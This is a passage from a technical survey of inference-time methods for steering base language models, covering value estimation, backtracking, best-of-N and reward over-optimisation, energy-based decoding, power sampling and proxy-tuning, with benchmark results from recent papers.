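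The gap remains even if every token has its own score. Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*, study scores that are sums of one term per token. Multiplying each token's probability by a factor for its own term is exact only at the last token, because every earlier position also needs a factor for what the remaining tokens will contribute. Omitting that second factor introduces error, and their upper bound on the total error grows roughly with the square of the length. Generating and scoring chunks of K tokens lowers this bound by a factor of about K.

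Lowering the temperature, a standard sampling setting, has the same limitation. It raises each next-token probability to a power greater than one and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model opens with "Sure" 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely continuations, and with the recipe's title 40% of the time, followed by only one possible continuation. The response that starts with the title is the most likely single response, at 40% compared with 6% for each of the others. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses and rescaling raises the title's share to 82%, but doing the same token by token lowers it to 31%.

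In Tan and colleagues' experiments, a method that approximates the whole-response version did better than low-temperature sampling in 8 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, it scored 62.6%, while low-temperature sampling scored 50.8%.

### Where values come from

An exact value is a sum over all possible completions, and there is no efficient way to compute it in general, even for simple requirements. Pachet and Roy (2026) prove this in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* for the requirement that a response have a certain length. They construct a model that writes a random string of zeros and ones and stops at once if the string solves a given logic puzzle. The probability of stopping at that length equals the share of strings that are solutions, so computing it means counting the solutions, which has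 no known efficient method.

The same proof covers lines with a fixed number of syllables. It concerns the worst case, where the model encodes a logic puzzle, which an ordinary language model need not do. But conditioning on a given opening is easy, because generation can start from it.

The most direct way to estimate a prefix's value is to have the base model complete it several times and average the scores of these rollouts. This takes a lot of computation. Suppose a 100-token response needs values for 20 candidate tokens at each position, with ten rollouts for each candidate. If rollouts average 50 tokens, the base model must generate a million tokens. Even then, if a prefix leads to a good ending only 1% of the time, all ten rollouts will miss the good endings about nine times out of ten.

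The method in *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) develops many partial responses in parallel, drops those with low scores and duplicates the better ones. It runs rollouts only to decide whether to rewrite the end of a low-scoring duplicate. With Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 87.8% of the Python problems in HumanEval and 78.4% of the problems in MATH500. It outperformed GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights. The method also sharpens the base model's distribution, so these figures don't isolate the contribution of the rollouts.

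One can also train a scorer on rollouts in advance, much as Yang and Klein trained FUDGE's classifier. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) notes that the scorer's predictions converge to the true values with enough data and a flexible enough network. Developers call a scorer for unfinished responses a process reward model, which *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) formally defines as an approximate value function.

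A reward model, by contrast, learns to score complete responses, usually from people's preferences. Some methods use one to score unfinished text anyway. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset of response pairs that records which response people preferred. When they cut both responses in a pair to the same length, the reward model scored the beginning of the preferred one higher in 57% of cases at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, compared with 50% for guessing.

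Even a perfect value function would not reach 100% on this test, because the first five tokens of a response contain little information about the rest. When GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, standing in for human judges, compared only the first five tokens, they preferred the beginning of the better response less than 45% of the time. Xie and colleagues then trained a process reward model on pairs of shortened responses. This raised the share of comparisons won or tied only from 56.3% to 57.0% for a method that adds a reward to each candidate token's logit, tested with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The share rose from 68.0% to 74.3% for a search over longer chunks.

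Learning a value function leaves the base model's weights fixed, but it requires training a second network, which has to run during generation. Even a narrow task can require a lot of data. In an experiment with strings of brackets, Rohatgi and colleagues used 10,000 completions to train a value function for a single 16-token opening.

### How errors accumulate

When the values are exact, each step multiplies the base probability by the value of the new prefix and divides it by the value of the old one, so most of the corrections cancel over a whole response, leaving only the final score and a constant. This works because the value of a prefix equals the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. In the two-step example, the value before the first token is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time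 Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) describes the true values as the solution of this kind of equation, called a Bellman equation.

Learned estimates generally don't satisfy this equation, so their errors don't cancel. Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this with a base model that writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability. A response is good if it contains no *c*, so exact conditioning gives *a* and *b* 50% each. If the estimated value is 10% too high whenever a prefix ends in *a*, the steered model writes *a* 52.4% of the time.

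The difference is hard to notice in 100 letters, but in 10,000 letters the steered model writes about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000. That gap is nearly five standard deviations, so the two distributions barely overlap. In general, the distance from the right distribution grows with the size of the error times the square root of the length, until the distributions are almost entirely separate.

An estimate can be fairly accurate and still fail to steer the output. In another of their examples, the base model writes zeros and ones with equal probability, and the score rewards ones. Exact reweighting would produce 73% ones. But if the estimated value lags one token behind, all candidates for the next token have the same estimate, and the output stays at 50% ones even though each estimate is within a factor of two of the true value.

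Errors do not build up in this way if the estimates satisfy the Bellman equation, because they are then the exact values for a slightly different score. The ratio of a tuned model's probability for a prefix to the base model's always satisfies the equation, so the log-ratio bias that reproduces a tuned model avoids the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why values implicit in a model's own probabilities seem to guide single tokens better than separately trained scorers do.

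### Repair by backtracking

The delayed estimate shows whether the previous token was a mistake, though it doesn't help choose the next token. Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, therefore deletes tokens as well as adding them. It weights adding a token by the base model's probability for that token times the estimated value of the resulting prefix, and it weights deleting the last token by the estimated value of the current prefix. VGB then picks its next move at random, with probability proportional to these weights.

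In the two-step example, suppose a bad scorer gives both openings a value of 0.5. Token-by-token steering and VGB would then both start with A 90% of the time. But after A, a good ending has a weight of only 0.01 and deletion has a weight of 0.5, so VGB deletes A 98% of the time. After B, the weights are 0.9 for a good ending and 0.5 for deletion, so VGB finishes 64% of the time.

If this process runs long enough, 91% of the complete responses it visits begin with B, which is the correct share. Stopping at the first complete response lowers the share to 78%, which is still far better than 10%.

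Backtracking works because the scores of complete responses are exact. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, under this condition, VGB comes as close as desired to the reweighted distribution, even if the values of unfinished responses are off by a constant factor. The total number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the response length, and a known refinement reduces this to the square. If the final scores are also wrong, backtracking cannot recover the right distribution.

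In the experiments, VGB stopped at the first complete response to save time. One task was to write a 32-token sentence without the letter "e" using Qwen2.5-0.5B. Instead of a trained scorer, VGB used a value estimate that depended only on whether an "e" had already appeared and how many tokens were left. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those from locally constrained decoding across a broad range of settings.

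The same model also wrote test cases for a Python function, this time with a trained value function. VGB's error in the distribution of lengths, measured against exact conditioning, was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for token-by-token steering. The two methods were about equal in the variety of the test cases and the types of data they contained. VGB usually needed more computation. These are short outputs with rules a program can check, so it is unclear how well backtracking would work for open-ended instructions.

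### The price of imperfect values

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026) prove in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* that in general no method can avoid the quadratic scaling. They count queries, each of which looks up the estimate for one prefix. With exact values and two possible tokens at each position, n queries are enough for a response of n tokens. If the estimates can be off by a constant factor, no method can guarantee a good approximation of the target with substantially fewer than n² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. This settles a question open since 2010.

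For a 1,000-token response, the difference is roughly that between a thousand queries and a million, ignoring constants. Some methods can make about n queries in parallel, so the waiting time may grow only in proportion to n, but the total work stays the same.

Fewer queries suffice if the target belongs to a known and suitably small class F of distributions. Their algorithm then needs about n · √(log |F|) queries, where |F| is the number of distributions in the class. For a class of a million distributions, the square root is only about 3.7.

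A simplified version of the algorithm shows why this helps. It starts by generating text from the average of all distributions in the class. When the estimate for a prefix is much higher than this average predicts, the algorithm discards every distribution that is inconsistent with the estimate, which removes at least half of them, and continues with the average of the rest. A class of a million distributions can shrink this way at most about 20 times. Once such mismatches become rare, the algorithm accepts or rejects complete responses so that their frequencies match the target.

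Golowich and colleagues present this as a model of test-time training, in which a system updates a model's weights while working on a particular problem. Feedback on partial responses shifts the distribution that generates the next attempts, much as a weight update would. The result suggests that updating weights can be more efficient than steering a fixed model because what the system learns from one prefix carries over to others.

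However, the saving depends on knowing the class, and the theorem doesn't involve a neural network. Knowing only that some setting of a large network's weights produces the target is not enough, because the class of all possible settings is too large. A network with 7 billion 16-bit weights has about exp(8 × 10¹⁰) possible settings, but for a 1,000-token response, the theorem guarantees a saving only for classes smaller than about exp(10⁶). The algorithm also has to go through the whole class, and the query count doesn't include this work.

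The theorem doesn't model ordinary instruction tuning either, which happens before the request arrives. The lower bound is on the computation needed to reach the right distribution. Reaching it with fixed weights is still possible, since backtracking does so in about n² steps. A tuned model that had learned the reweighted distribution's next-token probabilities would need only n steps, because training would already have built the values into its weights.

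### Limits that tuning shares

For some targets, no amount of data or training can build in the values exactly. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) considers texts that consist of a logic puzzle followed by a solution. A complete text is easy to check, but to generate one from left to right, a model has to compute, after reading the puzzle, whether any solution begins with a 1. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no next-token model can do this for all puzzles unless its running time or number of weights grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. Even approximating the next-token probabilities is too hard.

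*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a related theorem about base models filtered by a yes-or-no requirement. If P ≠ NP (some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find), then for certain base models and easily checked requirements, no efficient next-token model can produce exactly the responses that pass the filter. Preference-based training targets a similar reweighting of the base model, so in the worst case a tuned model can only approximate it.

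These proofs rely on specially constructed problems, and none shows that ordinary requests are this hard. The difficulty can also depend on the order of writing. A program can easily produce a large number followed by its prime factors if it picks the primes first and multiplies them, but a model that writes the number first would have to factor it. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that, if factoring is hard, every ordinary language model gets the distribution of such texts almost completely wrong once the numbers are long enough.

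In *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that could insert tokens anywhere would avoid the problem by writing the factors first and then putting their product in front. Lin and colleagues describe another solution that keeps the usual left-to-right order. The model first writes intermediate text that is not part of the answer, where it can choose the primes and multiply them, and then writes the number followed by its factors.

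## Searching for answers the base model rarely gives

A method can let the base model finish several responses and score only the results, so it doesn't need to estimate the value of unfinished ones. The score then reflects the whole text, including an egg in the last line of a recipe that was meant to be egg-free. But the base model has to write at least one good response unaided, and the less often it does, the more responses the method has to sample.

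### The arithmetic of best-of-N

Best-of-N draws N complete responses independently and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. If a single response is good with probability p, at least one of the N is good with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each response has probability p of answering the request, a 95% chance of getting at least one answer takes about 3/p responses. That is about 600 responses if one in 200 answers the request, and about three million if one in a million does. At 100 tokens each, three million responses come to 300 million tokens. Generating many responses in parallel on a GPU shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work.

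Best-of-N can return a response only if it is among the N drawn, so it raises the probability of any response at most N-fold, however high its score. Its KL divergence from the base model is therefore at most ln N, or about 6.4 for 600 responses. Soft best-of-N instead samples one of the N responses with probability proportional to exp(score/β). As Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) explain in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, its output distribution approaches the reweighted distribution as N grows, with an error of order 1/N.

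### Coverage and reward-model errors

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a base model's coverage relative to a target distribution q, such as that of an ideal assistant. With p as the base model's distribution, their coverage coefficient is

C(x) = Σ q(y | x) · q(y | x) / p(y | x)

The ratio q/p is how many times more likely a response is under the target than under the base model. C is the average of this ratio over the target's responses, so a high coefficient means poor coverage. If the target keeps only the good responses and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, C is one divided by their total probability under the base model. For example, C is 200 if one in 200 of the base model's responses is good.

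Poor coverage also limits how good the result can be, because reward models make errors. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on responses drawn from the base model. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any method that relies on such a reward model and any C from 16 up to the largest possible for that base model, there are cases where the method's average true reward falls short of the target's by at least

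¼ · √(C · ε²)

No amount of computation removes this loss. When ε is 0.01 points, the loss is about 0.035 points for C = 200 and 0.25 points for C = 10,000. It grows with C because ε² is an average over the base model's ordinary output. A reward model that is wrong by one point on one response in 10,000 has an ε of only 0.01, but a search for rare good responses is likely to find these rare errors too.

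Suppose the base model writes a good answer one time in 200 and, one time in 10,000, a bad answer that the reward model scores slightly above every good one. With 600 responses, best-of-N returns a good answer about 90% of the time. The success rate peaks at 91% with about 790 responses and falls to 37% with 10,000, because by then the pool usually contains one of these bad answers. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking, where the score keeps rising while the true quality falls.

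Huang and colleagues' guarantee for best-of-N reflects the same trade-off. Leaving out constants, a logarithm and the range of the rewards, the shortfall is at most

C/N + ε · √N

The first term shrinks as good responses enter the pool, and the second grows as errors enter it. In some cases, the loss provably does grow with √N. The best N depends on C and ε, which vary from prompt to prompt and which users rarely know.

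In their experiments, whether best-of-8,192 helped or harmed depended on the reward model. It lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small tuned model from Microsoft, on grade-school maths by 5.6% with a reward model of 1.4 billion weights, and raised it by 13.1% with one of 7 billion. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar peak with far fewer samples. As N increased from 2 to 48 for the tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, accuracy first rose and then fell, while the reward score kept rising.

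One remedy is to weaken the score's effect on the probabilities. Huang and colleagues multiply a response's probability by a factor that grows linearly with its score, or by zero if the score is below a threshold. If scores range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, this factor is at most about 10, whereas the exponential one can reach 22,000. With a suitable β, their method matches the lower bound up to a constant, but in some cases no β lets exponential reweighting do this. With the weak reward model, their method turned the loss of 5.6% into a gain of 0.9%. With the strong one, it did about as well as best-of-N.

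This protects against errors but does not make rare answers more common. Lin and Zhang try to make them more common with the reward model's gradient, which indicates which token would raise the score most. Where the tuned model is uncertain about the next token, their method inserts one chosen this way, lets the model continue, and keeps the best of a few attempts. It scored 54.0% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 52.5% for best-of-64, and took less than a third of the time. Without the gradient it still scored 52.9%, so most of the gain came from scoring short segments. They tested only tuned models, so it is unclear whether the inserted tokens could get a base model to answer requests it usually doesn't.

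### Revising one response repeatedly

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, apply search to base models. Their method, Energy-Based Decoding (EBD), starts with a small pool and then revises a single response:

1. The base model writes four responses and a reward model scores them. The best becomes the current response. The mean and standard deviation of the four scores set the scale for all later ones.
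2. EBD divides the current response into 12 blocks and cuts it at a randomly chosen boundary.
3. The base model keeps the text before the cut and writes a new ending.
4. The reward model scores the new response as a whole.
5. If the score is at least as high as before, the new response replaces the current one. If it is lower by d standard deviations, it does so with probability exp(−3.5 · d).

EBD runs steps 2 to 5 twelve times, limiting each response to 3,072 tokens and sampling from the base model's unmodified probabilities. It accepts a response half a standard deviation worse than the current one 17% of the time, and one a full standard deviation worse 3% of the time. Accepting some worse responses helps it move on from a response that no single new ending would improve.

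The target is the reweighted distribution, in which a response's probability depends on both the base model and the score. Yet step 5 uses only the score. To see why, write y for the current response, y′ for the new one and p* for the target. The Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard way to sample from a distribution known only up to a constant, accepts the change with probability equal to this ratio, or 1 if the ratio is larger:

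[ p*(y′) · P(propose y from y′) ] / [ p*(y) · P(propose y′ from y) ]

Both responses have the same text before the cut, so the ratio of their base probabilities, new to old, equals the ratio of their endings' probabilities. The base model also proposes the endings, so the ratio of the proposal probabilities, old to new, is the exact inverse. The two ratios cancel, leaving only the scores. If a new ending is a thousand times less likely than the old one, the base model already proposes it a thousand times less often, so it needs no further penalty.

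The cancellation requires the cut to be equally likely in both directions. EBD may not quite satisfy this, because the block boundaries depend on the length of the current response, which a new ending can change. Twelve steps are also too few to guarantee that the output follows the target distribution closely, so in practice EBD is a short guided search.

The 3.5 in step 5 corresponds to β = 1/3.5 in the reweighting formula, with scores measured in standard deviations. Each additional standard deviation multiplies a response's relative probability by about 33. A weaker setting can leave the base model's behavior largely unchanged. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a base model produces a politically slanted reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the neutral reply one point more. With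 β = 1, reweighting raises the neutral reply's probability to only 23%. Tripling the score gap raises it to 69%, but stronger rewards increase the risk of reward hacking.

### Results for five base models

Wang and colleagues tested EBD on five base models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. For every model, EBD scored higher than sampling a single ordinary response on all six benchmarks. The table shows the scores on AlpacaEval 2 and the average time per question across three open-ended benchmarks: AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and WritingBench, which tests longer writing.

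| Base model | Score, one response | Score, EBD | Seconds, one response | Seconds, EBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8.8 | 44.5 | 21 | 415 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 14.6 | 28.2 | 29 | 902 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 21.0 | 9 | 205 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 2.2 | 7.2 | 24 | 654 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.5 | 3.9 | 15 | 540 |

The rise for Qwen3-8B-Base is large for a model with fixed weights. Llama-3-8B stays below Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned model, which scored 5.9%. That figure is corrected for length, but Wang and colleagues don't say whether theirs are. On MT-Bench, Qwen3 rose from 6.1 to 7.7 and Llama from 3.0 to 3.7.

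EBD took roughly 20 to 35 times as long as generating a single response. The experiments ran without the usual software for fast batched generation, so a better implementation could shorten the absolute times. But EBD's 12 revisions must run one after another, whereas best-of-N can generate all its responses at once.

Wang and colleagues also compare the base models with their tuned versions and find that EBD closes a substantial part of the gap, matching or exceeding the tuned model in some cases. The two also succeed on different questions. Over 1,000 questions, the correlation between a base model's correct answers and its tuned version's rose from 0.26 to 0.39 on average, where 1 would mean success on exactly the same questions. Even two runs of the same model would fall short of 1, because sampling is random.

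Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. In the main results, EBD raises Llama-3-8B's AlpacaEval 2 score from 1.5 to 3.9, but in a later comparison of tuning stages the score rises only from 1.5 to 1.6. The paper labels the later figure an average but doesn't explain what it averages. For Qwen2.5-7B on Math500, one table shows a rise from 55.8% to 72.0% and another from 62.8% to 64.8%. Scores rise in every case, but the sizes of the gains are uncertain.

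The choice of reward model matters too. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.2% with a reward model of 0.6 billion weights but 47.0% with one of 1.7 billion. Wang and colleagues describe EBD as robust to the reward model's size, which fits the similar scores on Math500 but not those on HumanEval. The main results for the two Qwen models match those for the smallest reward model, which happened to do best on HumanEval.

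The most important missing comparison is with best-of-N. EBD scores 16 responses in all, so best-of-16 would be a natural baseline, and without it we can't tell how much the revisions add. In two of the paper's 30 examples, EBD accepted no revisions, and the final answer was the best of the first four responses. When Wang and colleagues searched for good settings, they got the highest accuracy, 81.4%, with an initial pool of 25 responses instead of four.

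*ETS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a reward-guided sampler with best-of-N, but on tuned models. At several points in a response, the sampler draws candidate continuations, estimates their values with rollouts and picks one with probability proportional to its value. The reward is 1 if a rollout's final answer agrees with the majority and 0 otherwise, so the method needs no reward model. But this reward works only when responses have a final answer to compare, which excludes open-ended requests such as one for a tiramisu recipe.

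With Qwen3-8B, the method averaged 69.3% on four tests of maths, science and coding, compared with 66.3% for best-of-N and 60.6% for a single response. It took 7.4 times as long as a single response, and best-of-N took 5.2 times as long. A faster version, which uses a smaller model for the rollouts, was no better than best-of-N. Guiding the search partway through a response therefore helps, but most of the improvement over a single response came from sampling several and choosing among them.

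### Sharpening without a reward model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use no reward model at all. Their method, power sampling, raises the probabilities of whole responses to a power greater than one, instead of those of single tokens as a low temperature does. It also uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule, but with the base model's own probabilities in place of scores. A single formula from Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino covers both approaches:

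p(y | x)^α · exp(score(y)/β), rescaled to sum to one

With α = 1, this is the reweighted distribution that EBD targets. With α above 1 and no score, it is power sampling. They also combine the two and choose the weights using a small set of prompts with known answers. A reward model that is wrong more often than right can get a negative weight.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, power sampling improved 12 of the 15 results on maths, science and coding, but lowered 13 of the 15 on open-ended tasks. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 55.8% to 66.4% on MATH500 but fell from 3.2 to 1.9 on WritingBench. Li and colleagues also found mixed results with the tuned Qwen3-8B. Power sampling raised its score from 60.0% to 70.8% on MATH500 and from 58.5% to 71.9% on HumanEval, a coding test, but lowered it from 34.3% to 28.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

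Sharpening helps when the base model's most likely responses are already answers, but otherwise it makes answers even rarer. In the earlier example, another line of sample queries is 10⁴⁸ times as likely as a good tiramisu recipe, and squaring the probabilities raises that ratio to 10⁹⁶. A reward model can favour the recipe if the base model ever writes it, but power sampling has no information that would let it do the same.

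It was also slower than EBD, taking 894 seconds per open-ended question with Qwen3-8B-Base. Wang and colleagues write that EBD often cuts the time by more than a factor of ten, but in their averages it does so only for Mistral on the maths, science and coding tests. In the other averages, EBD is 1.7 to 4.8 times as fast.

### Was the ability there all along?

Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary sampling can understate what a base model can do. Their best evidence comes from Qwen3-8B-Base. Power sampling alone raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 8.8 to 29.2, more than half of EBD's gain, without any outside information about which responses people prefer. Good answers to these prompts must therefore have been fairly likely already. However, power sampling slightly lowered the model's MT-Bench score and lowered its WritingBench score from 5.2 to 3.7.

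With EBD, too, the base model writes every token. The reward model picks one of four drafts and then influences 12 yes-or-no decisions. Together, these choices carry at most 14 bits of information per response, less than the 17 bits needed to specify one token in Qwen2's vocabulary. The facts and wording of an answer therefore have to come from the base model.

But these few bits reflect what the reward model has learned about good responses, usually from many human or AI preferences, which is the same kind of information that preference-based training uses. EBD can avoid training the base model because someone has already trained the reward model to judge its output. EBD's results show what the two models can do together, and only power sampling tests the base model by itself.

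For the weaker models, some of the gains are mainly in format. On GPQA, EBD raised Llama-3-8B from 15.2% to 23.7% and Mistral from 16.7% to 24.1%, but guessing among the four options would score 25%. In one example, a single ordinary response from Llama to a chemistry question contained only a textbook reference, while EBD produced one of the options. Choosing an option follows the instruction better, but scores at the level of guessing are no evidence of hidden chemistry knowledge. In another example, the paper counts a response as correct although it gives the name of option B and the right answer is C.

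Llama does much better on HumanEval, where its score rises from 29.9% to 50.6%. Each problem gives the beginning of a Python function, so the model can solve it by continuing the text. Coverage should be better here than on tasks where the model has to recognise that the prompt is a request.

The spread between models on AlpacaEval 2 also roughly fits differences in coverage. If a single response had the same chance of winning on every prompt, 16 independent responses would include a winner 77% of the time at Qwen3's 8.8% win rate, but only 22% of the time at Llama's 1.5%. EBD fell well short of both figures, but it did better with Qwen3 than with Llama.

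But a model's average score before the search does not fully explain its score afterward. Qwen2.5 started level with Qwen3 and ended at less than half its score, and Olmo 3 started higher than both. A model that always wins on some prompts and never on others gains nothing from extra samples, so two models with the same average can differ greatly in what a search will find. A reward model may also work better on one model's responses than on another's. The three models with the highest scores come from developers that put instruction data or text from their own tuned models into pretraining, which may have improved coverage. But the five models differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of that data.

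A more direct test comes from an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B on Math500. EBD raised the share of responses with an answer in the required box from 3.5% to 31.0%, but accuracy only from 1.7% to 2.4%. Wang and colleagues then tuned the model on Dolly, a set of instructions with responses. The tuned model scored 4.8% without EBD and 13.6% with it. Tuning alone added 3.1 points and EBD alone added 0.7, but together they added 11.9, probably because tuning made usable answers common enough for a search of 16 responses to find them.

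## Borrowing the difference between a tuned and an untuned model

Tuning a model with 70 billion weights takes far more computation than tuning one with 7 billion. If tuning changes both in roughly the same way, a developer can tune only the small one, measure how tuning changed its next-token predictions, and apply the same change to the large model's predictions.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, call this proxy-tuning. It is the DExperts formula with a small tuned model as the expert and its base as the anti-expert. Each token takes four steps:

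1. The large base model computes its logits, z.
2. The small tuned model computes its logits for the same text, z⁺.
3. The small untuned model does the same, giving z⁻.
4. The software applies softmax to z + z⁺ − z⁻, picks a token and appends it to the text that all three models read next.

Suppose the request is "Which cheese goes into tiramisu?" and only three words could come next. "Which" would start another question. With made-up logits, the sum works out like this:

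| | "Which" | "Mascarpone" | "Ricotta" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Small tuned model | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Small untuned model | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Large + tuned − untuned | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Resulting probability | 4% | 88% | 7% |

On its own, the large base model would probably write another question, and the small tuned model would probably name the wrong cheese. Adding the difference between the small tuned and untuned models' logits lowers the large model's logit for "Which" by 3, because tuning made further questions less likely. It also raises ricotta by half a point relative to mascarpone, but the large model scores mascarpone 3 points above ricotta, so mascarpone stays ahead.

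### Results with Llama 2

Liu and colleagues used Llama-2-7B and its chat version, which Meta had tuned on instructions and human preferences, to steer the 13B and 70B base models. They compared the results with Meta's chat models of those sizes. AlpacaFarm consists of 805 open-ended instructions, and responses are scored by their win rate against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. ToxiGen prompts are lists of hateful statements that the model should not continue, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. The last column shows how much of the gap between the 70B base and chat models proxy-tuning closed.

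| Benchmark | 70B base | 7B chat | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 97% |
| GSM8K, correct | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% | 53% |
| ToxiGen, toxic responses | 67.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% | 121% |

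Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap on average at 70B and 91% at 13B. The 70B average obscures a weak result in maths because the last row offsets it. In that row, the proxy-tuned model beat the directly tuned one by giving true answers more often, perhaps because direct tuning makes a model lose some of what it learned in pretraining.

By the same measure, the 7B chat model alone closes about 76% of the gap, so adding the 70B base model contributes only about 12 points. On AlpacaFarm, the test closest to ordinary instruction following, the small tuned model alone achieves nearly all of the gain.

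The pair of small models changed the most likely token at 17% of positions on AlpacaFarm, mostly near the beginning of the response. But guiding only the first few tokens worked poorly, because the base model tended to return to endless repetition afterwards. In maths answers, the pair had more effect on setting up calculations than on their results. It raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 13 percentage points to the left of an equals sign and 6 points to the right.

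One AlpacaFarm instruction asks for actors who started their careers on Broadway. Llama-2-7B with Hewitt and colleagues' three rules listed musicals and films. Llama-2-13B without steering repeated the question as a Yahoo Answers heading until it reached its output limit. With proxy-tuning, the same 13B model named Hugh Jackman and Audra McDonald and some of their shows.

The method worked less well on code. The expert was a Code Llama model, which is Llama-2-7B trained further on a large amount of code. With ten attempts per problem, it solved 69% of HumanEval on its own but only 66% when it steered the 13B base model. When it steered the 70B base model, the score was 71%, compared with 89% for the directly tuned 70B model. The formula can also be read as adding the difference between the large and small base models to the small tuned model. Liu and colleagues suspect that this difference,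 which reflects general pretraining, adds little once the small model has specialised.

### Deriving the sum from a reward

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, arrive at the same formula by treating tuning as the pursuit of a reward. Suppose tuning maximises the average reward of the responses minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. The ideal result is the reweighted distribution, with the reward as the score. This also works in reverse: any tuned model is the ideal result for the reward

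r(x, y) = β · log( p⁺(y | x) / p⁻(y | x) )

where p⁺ is the tuned model and p⁻ its base. Mitchell and colleagues take this reward from a small pair and use it to reweight a large base model p, which gives

p′(y | x) = p(y | x) · p⁺(y | x) / p⁻(y | x) / Z(x)

They call the method emulated fine-tuning. It assumes that the small model's reward is also the right one for the large model.

The formula applies to whole responses, but the sampler rescales the probabilities at each token, which is an approximation. Suppose a response is one word from its end. The small base model gives two possible words 50% each, and the small tuned model gives them 80% and 20%, so the ratios are 1.6 and 0.4. The average of these ratios, weighted by the small base model's probabilities, is 1, so no correction is needed earlier in the response. If the large base model gives the two words 90% and 10%, the average weighted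 by its probabilities is 1.48. An exact sampler would therefore have made this opening 1.48 times as likely, but the token-by-token sampler leaves out this correction.

Mitchell and colleagues used the formula to separate the effects of pretraining and tuning. They combined large-scale pretraining with small-scale tuning, and the reverse, for Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon. GPT-4 judged the responses to 256 prompts from each of two datasets. Large tuned models were more factually accurate than small ones, and a large base model combined with a small pair, one tuned and one untuned, achieved nearly 70% of that improvement. Larger-scale tuning mainly made responses more helpful, and a small pair cannot fully provide this benefit.

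The accuracy figures depend heavily on GPT-4's judgments. GPT-4 agreed with paid human raters only 61% of the time on whether a response contained a factual error. Mitchell and colleagues checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

The method also makes it possible to adjust behavior that direct tuning fixes in advance. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one small model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then mixed the two models' differences from their untuned version in varying proportions during generation. This let them trade helpfulness against harmlessness without further training.

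### Joining different vocabularies

Adding logits requires all three models to have the same vocabulary. One model might treat "tiramisu" as a single token while another splits it into "tir", "amis" and "u", so their lists of logits cover different tokens. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes, the units in which computers store text. An unaccented English letter takes one byte.

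If the text so far ends in "tir", the next byte could come from a new token that starts after "tir" or from a longer token, such as "tiramisu", that includes these letters. The method considers every valid way of dividing the text into tokens and adds up the probabilities of those with the same next byte. Every model then has a distribution over the same 256 bytes, and proxy-tuning can use the log probabilities of these bytes as logits.

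Hayase and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with the tuned and untuned versions of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which has a different vocabulary.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B base | Tuned OLMo 2 1B | Llama-3.1-8B proxy-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.9% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| GSM8K | 55.3% | 51.9% | 76.6% |
| MMLU | 27.8% | 35.2% | 59.5% |

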